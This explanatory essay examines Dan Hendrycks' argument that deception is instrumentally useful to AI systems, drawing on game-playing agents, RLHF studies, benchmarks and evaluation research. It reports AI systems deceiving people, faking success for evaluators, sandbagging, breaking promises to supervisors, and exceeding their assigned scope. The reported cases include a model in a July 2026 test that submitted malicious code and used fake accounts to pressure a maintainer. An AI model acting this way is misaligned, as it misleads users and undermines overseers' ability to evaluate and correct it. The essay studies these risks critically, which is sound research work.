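# Dan Hendrycks' argument that deception is instrumentally useful to AI systems

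## What Hendrycks claims, and where

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, which works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI). He has argued in several texts since 2022 that deceiving people is a useful means to many ends, and that AI systems may therefore come to deceive people even when nobody sets out to build a deceptive system. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a means an instrumental goal, which is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve a further goal, as most people pursue money. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

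Developers control AI systems largely by watching what the systems do and correcting what they do wrong. A system that misleads its developers about its behavior escapes that correction, which also makes its other faults harder to find and fix.

### The texts

Hendrycks makes the case in two papers and a textbook. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will spread AI systems with undesirable traits, including deception. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the ways AI could lead to disaster into malicious use, an AI race, organizational accidents and "rogue" AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests. Deception has its own section under rogue AIs and is mentioned again under the AI race. According to a footnote in each, the papers address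 a wide audience in a simplified style, whereas their authors mostly write for empirical AI researchers. Neither paper reports new experiments on deception, and much of the argument rests on analogies with birds, carmakers and politicians.

Hendrycks' textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is for upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates. He set out to gather scattered knowledge about AI risk and make its core ideas more precise. The Library of Congress catalogued the book in 2024, and the publisher dates the first edition 2025. The first chapter covers the same material as the *Overview*, often in the same words. Section 3.4, on alignment, contains his fullest treatment of deception, about seven pages. A much later chapter, on collective action, includes a section on evolutionary pressures.

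The idea is older than these three. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed deception among eight "speculative" hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers. They wrote that it is "commonly incentivized" and that smarter agents succeed at it more often. Hendrycks also wrote a survey of cases, *AI Deception* (2023), with Peter Park, Simon Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara and Michael Chen.

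### What counts as deception

In the textbook, Hendrycks defines AI deception as a process in which an AI system "causes a human to believe something false". Because the definition depends only on the effect on the human, it covers falsehoods with different causes. A system may deceive because deception serves its goal. For example, a system promoting a product may find that subtly misleading customers increases sales, and when researchers trained a system on the board game Stratego, it learned to bluff. A system may also deceive by error, as when a language model without current data gives a student an outdated gasoline price. It may imitate mistakes in the human writing it learned from, as when GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answered that cracking your knuckles could lead to arthritis. Or a human, such as a propagandist who wants convincing disinformation, may instruct it to deceive.

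Hendrycks' argument requires deception that is instrumental to the AI system's own goal. Deception ordered by a propagandist serves the propagandist's goal, and errors and imitated misconceptions serve no one's. Even a long list of false statements by chatbots is therefore weak evidence for his thesis, because most of them could be errors or imitated misconceptions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines deception more narrowly than Hendrycks does, as "the ability to mislead in order to achieve one's goals". This is closer to ordinary usage, which doesn't count an honest mistake as deception. But it makes "deception is instrumentally useful" true almost by definition, so the open question becomes how often deception occurs. Under Hendrycks' broader definition, one can still ask whether a particular falsehood served a goal.

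Hendrycks thinks that advances in general capability may eliminate deception by imitation, since a better system will correctly identify the knuckle story as a myth. He thinks deception that serves a hidden goal may instead get worse as capability increases.

### Neither malice nor self-awareness

Hendrycks insists that deception requires neither ill will nor self-awareness. This is partly a matter of definition. If deceiving means causing a false belief, then a system with no inner life can do it, and the harm to the person who relies on the falsehood is the same. His more substantial reason is that deception can arise from a process that nobody, including the deceiver, intends.

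Hendrycks takes his examples from biology. When a predator approaches, a bird called the killdeer lands some distance from its nest and acts injured, which draws the predator away. Some viruses evade the body's defenses by changing their surface proteins. Neither plans this; their ancestors happened to behave in these ways and left more descendants. Hendrycks calls such behavior selfish, in a technical sense taken from evolutionary biology. It spreads the organism's own information at the expense of others, and the term implies no motive. An AI system's information is its code, learned parameters or design. By this definition, an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless is selfish, even if, as he notes, it does not know what a human is.

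The killdeer example shows that deception without intent is possible. Hendrycks needs further premises to show that AI systems face similar pressures. His general claim doesn't require self-awareness, but the cases that worry him most assume it. When he explains in the textbook how a system might hide its real goal from its developers, he begins by supposing that the system is "self-aware" and can work out that it must pass their evaluations.

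Hendrycks argues that an AI system could read people extremely well, as a skilled deceiver must, without any wish to benefit them. He distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to model what another person thinks and feels, from emotional empathy, which is feeling it too, and compassionate empathy, which is being moved to help. As a human parallel, he cites evidence that psychopaths often score high on cognitive empathy.

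### The argument in steps

In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues give numbered premises for the risk that AI systems will seek power, and again for the risk from natural selection. The section on deception ends with a short paragraph instead. Assembled from the three texts, its argument runs roughly like this:

1. **Usefulness.** For many goals, including goals that have nothing deceptive about them, giving people false beliefs is an effective means.
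2. **Fallible evaluators.** Developers reward, approve and release AI systems on the strength of evaluations that a system can pass by making a false impression.
3. **Competition.** Many different AI systems compete for use, and people copy and keep those that seem to perform best, including some whose success rests on deception that no one has noticed.
4. **Capability.** As AI systems become more capable, they get better at finding deceptive strategies and at concealing them, and human evaluators may not keep up.
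5. **Conclusion.** Unless people work against it, AI systems will tend to become deceptive, and tests of outward behavior alone will not reliably reveal it.

The premises about usefulness, evaluators and competition each give a separate reason to expect deception, and the premise about capability strengthens all three. An objection to one reason may therefore not affect the others.

In the argument from usefulness, deception is a means to an agent's goal. People stand in the agent's way or could help it, and giving them a false belief makes success more likely. This argument requires a system that pursues goals with some consistency, so a critic who doubts that AI systems have goals in any robust sense will reject it.

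Deception can also arise through evaluators, the people or programs that score an AI system's behavior in training or testing. This route requires less of the system than the one from usefulness. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so if an evaluator mistakes a misleading answer for a good one, training strengthens the misleading answer, whether or not the system had a goal. Deceptive evaluation gaming is Hendrycks' term for getting a better score by giving the evaluator a false belief. When the evaluator is a program, his definition of deception applies only if a human relies on the score and is misled by it. An extreme form is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation in order to pursue a hidden goal later. The treacherous turn is the moment when such a system stops behaving well and pursues that goal. For a deceptively aligned system, a high score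 is itself an instrumental goal, so the route through evaluators overlaps with the one from usefulness.

Selection works on whole populations and doesn't require any individual system to learn. In natural selection, a population changes because some variants leave more copies or last longer than others, and pass on their traits. An AI system's fitness is the degree to which people or other systems copy it, imitate it or keep it in use. If undetected deception raises fitness, deceptive systems become more common, much as a popular feature spreads from one web browser to its rivals. In domestication, which Hendrycks calls artificial selection, humans control which systems are reproduced and by what criteria, as a dog breeder does. Hendrycks doubts that the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters much for AI. In his view, a company that picks the most competitive system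 in order to survive is itself carrying out natural selection.

### Two kinds of convergence

Others reasoned from usefulness before Hendrycks did. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with nearly every goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in *Superintelligence* (2014) as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. Neither author lists deception among these shared goals, though it is central to Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn.

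Hendrycks sets himself apart from this tradition. A table in an appendix to the 2023 paper compares an older view, in which unreliable training produces a misaligned AI, with his own "evolutionary" view. His view has "fitness convergence" in place of "instrumental convergence", and selfish behavior "with or without intent" in place of the belief that AI systems will intend to disempower humanity. He writes there that earlier accounts rely on "fragile mechanisms", such as a flaw in training that happens to give a system the wrong goal. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, and he thinks AI development plainly supplies all three, which makes the risk "a question of degree".

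The main text of the paper gives fitness convergence a more specific meaning. If AI systems can rewrite their own values, those that come to value their own propagation above everything else will outcompete the rest, until the influential systems value little besides fitness. The claim about deception doesn't depend on this strong and distant prediction. Deception will spread if deceptive systems leave more copies than others, whatever they value.

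Selection may not be a stronger basis for the argument than usefulness. It is hard to deny that some selection takes place among AI systems, since people plainly keep some and drop others, but this doesn't show that selection favors deception. For that, Hendrycks has to show that deception helps AI systems compete, and here he relies on its usefulness. In his scenario of a competitive economy, the agents that win are those that deceive "in order to fulfill their goals". The evolutionary view also counts against the argument in some cases. Hendrycks himself points out that seeking power or preserving oneself can lower fitness in a world of many agents, and that an AI system obsessed with making paperclips, Bostrom's example, would fare badly among competitors without the obsession. By the same reasoning, deception lowers fitness wherever people catch it often enough and punish it.

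The *Overview* ranks the two lines of thought as the selection paper does. Hendrycks and colleagues open its chapter on rogue AIs by contrasting "robust processes including evolution" with the "more speculative technical mechanisms" discussed later, which include deception. In section 3.4 of the textbook, Hendrycks instead starts from an agent and its goals. The thesis appears in a review answer on the book's companion site, under *Alignment*: deception "can be instrumentally useful for accomplishing many goals". He qualifies this by saying that deception is more likely to be a good strategy for systems with little oversight or unscrupulous operators, and that a system with very short-term goals would gain little from deceptive alignment. He classes deceptive alignment as a tail risk, an improbable outcome with very large consequences.

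### How strong is the claim?

The wording varies a good deal in strength, sometimes within one text. In the textbook, deception "may be a useful strategy". In the *Overview*, it is "plausible" that AI systems could learn to deceive. The wording varies most in the selection paper. In its discussion of animal deception, Hendrycks writes only that natural selection "might favor" AI systems that use deceptive strategies. The phrase "will tend to be deceptive" appears in a story that he labels speculative and far from certain. But in the abstract, competitive pressures "will give rise to" agents that deceive others, and in the executive summary, the most successful AI systems "will be those able to deceive humans".

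Hendrycks' examples support "might". The stronger claim, "will", also requires competition to be intense and detection to lag behind, and he concedes in the conclusion that the intensity of the pressure remains open. The textbook's milder language could reflect second thoughts or just the style of a book for students, but section 3.4 contains no retraction.

The textbook is the latest of the three texts. In 2026 Hendrycks also covered incidents for the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that AI agents inside OpenAI had communicated and collaborated before a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) covered a new benchmark of how often AI models cheat on tasks in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Covert cooperation and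 cheating are closely related to deception, but they meet the textbook's definition only if a human came to believe something false. They support the instrumental claim only if that false belief helped the system achieve its goal.

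## Deception as a means to an AI system's goal

### The mechanism

Hendrycks gives the example of a system that promotes a product. Suppose the system's goal is to sell as many vacuum cleaners as possible. Customers decide whether to buy partly on what they believe about the machine, so a customer who wrongly believes that the motor will last twenty years is more likely to buy it. A system that tries many sales messages and keeps the ones that work will drift toward exaggerating the motor's life, even if it had no tendency to exaggerate at the start. A system that can plan may arrive at these messages without trial and error, by predicting how customers would react.

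*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception formally. A signaler sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the signaler, the action is a rational response to the belief, and the belief differs from what the signaler believes. The second condition means that the receiver can reason correctly and still lose out because the information is misleading. A system that gives an outdated gasoline price isn't deceptive under this definition, since it gains nothing from the error.

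According to the survey, systems with enough incentive and capability "inevitably" deceive once something in their situation, such as a gap in supervision, triggers it. This claim is stronger than anything in Hendrycks' textbook. It is also nearly true by definition, since if a system stayed honest, one could always say that its incentive or trigger was too weak.

### When deception pays

An agent that chooses well will compare deception with the best honest alternative. The numbers that follow are invented. Let an honest sales pitch be worth 6 to the system, a deceptive pitch that nobody detects 10, and a deceptive pitch that somebody detects −5, because the customer returns the machine and warns others. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of deceiving is

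10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 − 15*p*.

Deception is worth more than honesty, which is worth 6, only if the chance of detection, *p*, is below 4/15, or about 27%. Deception is worth 8.5 if that chance is 10% and 2.5 if it is 50%.

Hendrycks doesn't explain why weak oversight and unscrupulous operators should make deception a better strategy, but the example suggests a reason for each. Weak oversight lowers *p*, the chance of detection. An unscrupulous operator changes the payoffs, because a company that ignores complaints will not correct the system for misleading people. If detected deception is worth 0 to the system instead of −5, deception is the better strategy whenever the chance of detection is below 40%.

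Lying also becomes less useful the longer a relationship lasts. Suppose a lie must survive several independent checks, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. After six checks the total chance of exposure is 26.5%, and the lie is still barely worth telling. A seventh check raises the chance to 30%, which makes honesty the better choice. A system that deals with the same well-informed people every day therefore has less to gain from lying than one that meets each customer once.

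Deception can also serve an agent that seeks power, which Hendrycks broadly defines as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Such an agent might deceive people to gain power, for instance by passing for a human or misrepresenting its abilities. It might also hide how much power it already has so that nobody stops it. Gaining power would then make deception less risky, because an agent that controls the records of its own behavior is harder to catch, and one that its operators cannot do without has less to fear from being caught. But this part of the argument only covers agents that have reason to seek power, and in the *Overview* Hendrycks and colleagues say this might be so "in some cases".

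### Evidence from games

Hendrycks cites a program that learned to bluff at Stratego although nobody had explicitly trained or instructed it to. Stratego players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so a weak piece that advances boldly can pass for a strong one. *AI Deception*, the 2023 survey he wrote with Peter Park and others, collects similar cases. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, scared professional players into folding by betting heavily on a hand that was not the best at the table. In 2017 a Meta team trained a program to negotiate over a set of items, and it learned to feign interest in items it did not want so that giving them up later would look like a concession. The team wrote that the program had learned this "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals", which is very close to Hendrycks' argument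 that deception is instrumentally useful to AI systems.

The most disputed case is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. In 2022 its makers described it as trained to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. They trained it on a "truthful" subset of their data, and also trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

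Park and colleagues went through the game transcripts and found many deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. Cicero made the plan before the promise, so a change of mind cannot explain why it broke its word. Other examples are weaker because Cicero may have planned to keep its promise when it made it. For instance, it agreed on a demilitarized zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

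Hendrycks' texts classify a third example differently. After Cicero had been offline for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues, including Hendrycks, call this a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero's position by making it seem human. In the textbook, Hendrycks treats the same message as imitation, since Cicero had probably picked up such remarks from its training data. The textbook's explanation seems more likely, but a transcript alone can't show whether a falsehood served a goal.

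Cicero won the game with the North Sea plot, holding more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say its deception helped, but they did not compare Cicero with a more honest version of the program. The transcripts show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often it did so or how much it gained from it.

These games reward bluffing by design, so they reveal little about how often deception would be useful in, say, customer service. In poker, learning to bluff is part of learning to play, and Park and colleagues write that some situations "naturally lend themselves" to learning deception. The games are better evidence that AI systems can learn to deceive when it helps them reach a goal, because the programs did so without anyone pointing out that it would help. Cicero's developers also tried to train it to be honest and failed, although honesty is hard to train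 in a game that rewards betrayal.

In a well-known case outside games, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, had the model hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given it hints when it got stuck, but none of the hints suggested lying. The case illustrates how deception can help an AI system reach its goal, though it is a single anecdote.

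### Useful, and rational to choose

In section 3.4.6 of the textbook, Hendrycks examines the claim that AI systems will seek power more strictly than he examines the claim about deception. He points out that "power is instrumentally useful" is mostly a tautology if power means the ability to achieve many goals. The more interesting question is whether seeking power is rational. For example, someone who hates traffic could become president and get a motorcade, but would do better to avoid rush hour. He gives three reasons why seeking power may be irrational: it can take too much time and effort, others may retaliate, and it may conflict with the agent's values.

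He doesn't apply this test to deception, but it fits fairly well. Cost is the weakest of the three reasons here, since a false sentence takes no more effort to produce than a true one. The effort comes later, in keeping the story consistent with whatever the other party finds out. Honesty is also often nearly as good. If honesty in the sales example were worth 9 instead of 6, deception would be the better choice only if the chance of detection were below about 7%.

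Retaliation is a stronger reason for an AI system not to deceive. Customers leave, operators retrain or withdraw the system, and other agents stop cooperating with it. But people can only retaliate against deception they discover, so this reason is only as strong as their ability to detect it. The system's values could remove the incentive entirely. If the system in the example counted any lie as a loss of 4 or more, it would never gain by deceiving, however poor the oversight. But developers may not be able to give a system such values reliably, and Cicero is a discouraging precedent.

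Hendrycks' claim that deception is a good strategy for "many goals" is not enough to predict how often AI systems will deceive. Many goals could still be a small share of the goals that people give AI systems, and one could write an equally long list of goals for which honesty works better. Whether deception works better also depends on the situation at least as much as on the goal. Someone who wants to sell vacuum cleaners has more reason to lie to a stranger than to a regular customer with a warranty, with whom honesty works better. A prediction would require knowing how often AI systems are in situations where deception works better than the best honest option, and how often they notice.

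### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to measuring this. Hendrycks is a co-author. The researchers tested 30 language models on 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and separately ask it about the fact several times in neutral terms. They count a lie when the model's answer under pressure contradicts its consistent neutral answer. Evasions don't count, and neither do honest mistakes, because a model that is wrong in both settings has not contradicted itself.

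The paper lists lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). This fits Hendrycks' view that general progress will not eliminate deception, but it doesn't show that capability causes lying. Ren and colleagues think higher honesty scores probably reflect design decisions and fine-tuning. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

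The lying rates are also an imperfect measure of instrumental deception. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt in the MASK benchmark. Some put the model in a role where the truth is inconvenient, which is close to Hendrycks' salesman example. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation, and a model that complies is following instructions. Ren and colleagues found that no one kind of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so the instructed cases alone don't explain the result. But they built the intent to mislead into the prompts and did not check whether the models had it. MASK shows that models will readily say what they otherwise deny when a prompt calls for it, but it does not show that they lie to advance a goal of their own.

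### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an AI model tried to mislead a real person during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and, according to AISI (2026), caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

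The case closely fits Hendrycks' mechanism. The goal was not itself deceptive, but another person's decision blocked it, and a false belief about who was behind the accounts would have helped achieve it. If the maintainer was not deceived, this was only an attempt at deception.

The model, however, described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. If it thought the maintainer was a fictional character, the fake accounts might be no more significant than a bluff in Diplomacy. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by replaying the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It also kept attacking in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models they tested in this way frequently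 did the same. The researchers see support for "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly concludes that its approach is acceptable. A mistaken belief that everything was a game is therefore unlikely to fully explain the model's behaviour.

The incident is weaker evidence of how common such behavior is, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations, but a model can overstep its task without deceiving anyone.

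## How training and testing can reward deception

Deception can also arise in training, even if the system has no goal of its own. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system tries many behaviors, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score depends on what the evaluator believes, so a convincing imitation of success can score as high as real success.

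### The robot claw

Hendrycks gives a very simple example of deceptive evaluation gaming, in which a robotic claw was trained to pick up a ball while people judged it through a single camera. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it was holding the ball, and the people rewarded it. They would have noticed if they had had a second camera.

The claw was not aware of being watched and did nothing to hide the trick. The example is good evidence that scoring can produce deception without intent, but it provides little evidence about whether a system would adapt its deception to a more careful evaluator.

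A little algebra shows when training favors the imitation. Suppose a system gets a share *c* of its answers right, and the evaluator approves a share *a* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The evaluator then approves this share of all answers:

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*

Training can raise this share by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. With invented values of 50% for *c*, 90% for *a* and 40% for *f*, the approval rate is 65%. If wrong answers become convincing enough to win approval 65% of the time, the rate rises to 77.5%. To reach that rate honestly, the system would have to get 75% of its answers right instead of 50%. On hard tasks, learning to convince may be much easier. More convincing wrong answers also weaken the incentive to be right, because a right answer is then only 25 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong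 one, down from 50.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. The researchers trained small models on two tasks: answering questions about long passages and arguing for the answer, and writing short programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the output from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

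The models became more persuasive but barely more accurate:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

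After training, the question-answering model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and argued for them more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before, so their mistakes were not simply due to less effort. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the answer was actually correct, accuracy rose and the models' errors misled people far less. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it traces the problem to the score.

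The programming result depends on a weak reward, given to programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. But the researchers chose this reward because their evaluators judged programs in much the same way, and because its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The study doesn't show that the models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. The models deceived people in Hendrycks' broad sense, by causing false beliefs, but they may only have become better at arguing for whatever answer they gave.

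Hendrycks expects this problem to get worse as systems become more capable, much as adults can sometimes fool children. People may also become too slow to check AI systems and leave the checking to other AI systems. He doesn't know whether these evaluators would be reliable. But so far, researchers have found it easier to fool AI models with specially designed inputs than to protect them.

### Volkswagen and deceptive alignment

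Hendrycks uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a system that can tell when someone is testing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency limited how much pollution cars could emit. Volkswagen built software that detected an official test and switched the car to a cleaner setting. After the test, the car went back to emitting illegal amounts. Researchers eventually exposed the fraud with a better test.

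The Volkswagen case shows that a product can pass a test by meeting the standard only while it is being tested. But the company's engineers understood the test and planned the deception. The software carried out their plan and did not learn the trick through training that rewarded low readings. A scheming AI system would resemble the company more than the car, and the dispute is over whether training would ever produce such a system.

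A system can deceptively game its evaluations without being deceptively aligned. It may do so because high scores are all it pursues or, like the claw, because training strengthened a trick that worked. A deceptively aligned system wants high scores only as a means to something else. Such a system must have a goal that conflicts with what its developers want, understand that they are evaluating it, and expect more freedom once it has passed, for instance because they will release it or watch it less closely.

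A system also has a reason to deceive only if it values later gains enough, which is why Hendrycks makes an exception for systems with very short-term goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can pursue its hidden goal at once and gain 1 before its developers stop it, or behave well for 50 rounds of evaluation and then gain 100. If the system values a gain 10% less for each round of delay, the later gain is worth only about 0.5 now, less than the 1 it could gain immediately. If it values the gain 1% less per round, the later gain is worth about 60. A small difference in this rate therefore determines whether the system has any reason to deceive.

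If all the conditions hold, the system may behave perfectly for a long time and then make a treacherous turn, openly or in secret. Developers could set a trap by making the system believe that nobody is watching. Hendrycks thinks this would catch unsophisticated systems, but more capable ones would recognize the trap and keep behaving well. He therefore wants researchers to inspect the internal workings of AI systems. He suggests learning from work on Trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when triggered.

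Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity and that had worked almost perfectly on a model with a planted Trojan. On their own models, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, it did little better than chance. Their models were not deceptively aligned, so the method might still work on one that was. But detecting deception that researchers planted is weak evidence that a method can detect deception that arose on its own.

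### What penalties cannot remove

Hendrycks argues in section 4.2.1 of the selection paper that developers cannot remove all deception by penalizing it whenever they find it. An agent that behaves well whenever it might be caught, and deceives only when it is safe to do so, never incurs the penalty. He compares it to a prisoner who stays calm and cooperative until release and then returns to crime. Heavier penalties don't solve the problem. In the earlier sales example, making detected deception ten times as costly lowers the chance of detection at which lying stops being worthwhile from about 27% to about 7%, but lying is still worthwhile when the chance is lower than that.

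Hendrycks draws a human parallel from the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, sometimes severely, yet both persist. Boehm argues that people with predatory tendencies mostly restrain themselves when they would face punishment, so the tendencies survive and pass to their children.

The parallel has limits, because developers can put an AI system through the same temptation a thousand times and vary the situation each time, which a society cannot do with a person. They can also look inside the system and change it directly. And by Boehm's account, punishment works most of the time, since predatory people usually don't dare to act. A system that deceives only when it is certain of escaping detection would be much less of a problem than one that deceives freely, at least until it had enough power that detection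 no longer mattered.

The argument also assumes that the hidden tendency already exists. It explains why penalties might fail to remove the tendency, but not how a system would acquire it. Hendrycks answers partly that systems vary and that those that conceal their selfishness are less likely to be shut down, so selection among deployed systems favors concealment. He also describes an agent with only slight selfish tendencies that passes its tests without hiding anything, then becomes more selfish after release, when greater power makes selfishness useful. Tests before release could not expose its plan because it had not yet formed one.

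Making AI systems honest about their beliefs would not be enough either. Hendrycks points out that a system that sincerely believes a dangerous plan is safe could say so without lying. Claude Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its human targets were simulated, which may be an example of this.

### From habit to plan

A critic can accept the claw example and still doubt the treacherous turn. Training might teach a system many separate tricks, each tied to the situation in which it was rewarded. A model that has learned to disable difficult software tests need not have learned anything about evaluators in general, let alone formed a secret plan for after its release.

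*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how general such habits are. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. This is hard to measure because following the grader and following the developers' intentions usually lead to the same behavior. The researchers separated the two by changing the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction each believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

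They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish its coding task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late version reasoned: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

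The 87% was close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it read any invented documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards task completion changed little. Those about a grader that rewards honesty made the model mostly keep its promise. This is encouraging if developers can make sure that graders reward honesty, but less so if the model stops being honest whenever it thinks nobody is grading.

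The result held in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports. The tendency to follow the grader also grew during training, though unevenly across tests, in a broader set of 14 coding tests that measured harmless choices of programming style. These results come from a single training run and mostly from coding, so they may not carry over to models that have had safety training.

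The result most relevant to the critic's point comes from models that another group had trained to cheat on tests. A narrow habit of cheating should not affect how a model chooses between two equally good ways of writing a program. Yet Højmark and colleagues found that after this training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Training on a specific form of cheating can produce a more general tendency to follow the grader's preferences, but how much seems to depend on the model.

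A general focus on the grader is not deceptive alignment. A model might pursue high scores for their own sake, with no hidden goal to act on later, or it might pursue them to protect some other goal. The researchers' measure doesn't distinguish between the two. So the critic is right that a treacherous turn requires something more, although a model that pursues only scores could also behave badly in situations it treats as unscored.

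Some models already try to manage what an evaluator will think. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This goes much further than the claw example, since the model anticipated an evaluator's suspicion and acted to avoid it.

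Awareness of evaluation also makes it harder to train deception away. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). According to Højmark and colleagues, this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Such a model may learn only in which situations graders want good behavior. Awareness of evaluation also weakens the tests for reward-seeking. In some transcripts, models recognized that the choice between grader and user was a test, and sided with the user because they expected this to score well.

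### Which traits spread in training

Several groups have used mathematics from evolutionary biology to predict which behaviors training will strengthen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes under selection. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and in training, reward takes the place of fitness. In a small simulation where reward depended on the quality of an action and not on the trait itself, traits that tended to accompany high-quality actions still became more common, and traits that tended to accompany poor ones became rarer. Training can therefore strengthen deception without the evaluator rewarding it as such, if deceptive answers score better on average than honest ones.

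The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related formula to the training of an actual model:

Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*

Here *π* is how common a behavior is, *Ā* is how much better it scores than the alternatives, *κη* is a constant for the speed of learning, and Δ*θ* is the resulting change in the model's tendency toward the behavior. So a behavior that appears in 1% of attempts needs ten times the advantage of one that appears in 10% to produce the same change. With the constant estimated from a single run, predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether training would amplify or suppress particular kinds of misbehavior.

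This suggests that developers could forecast some deception before training begins. But the forecasts covered misbehavior that a grader had detected. The same calculation should apply to deception that graders miss, but nobody can measure how common that deception is at the start.

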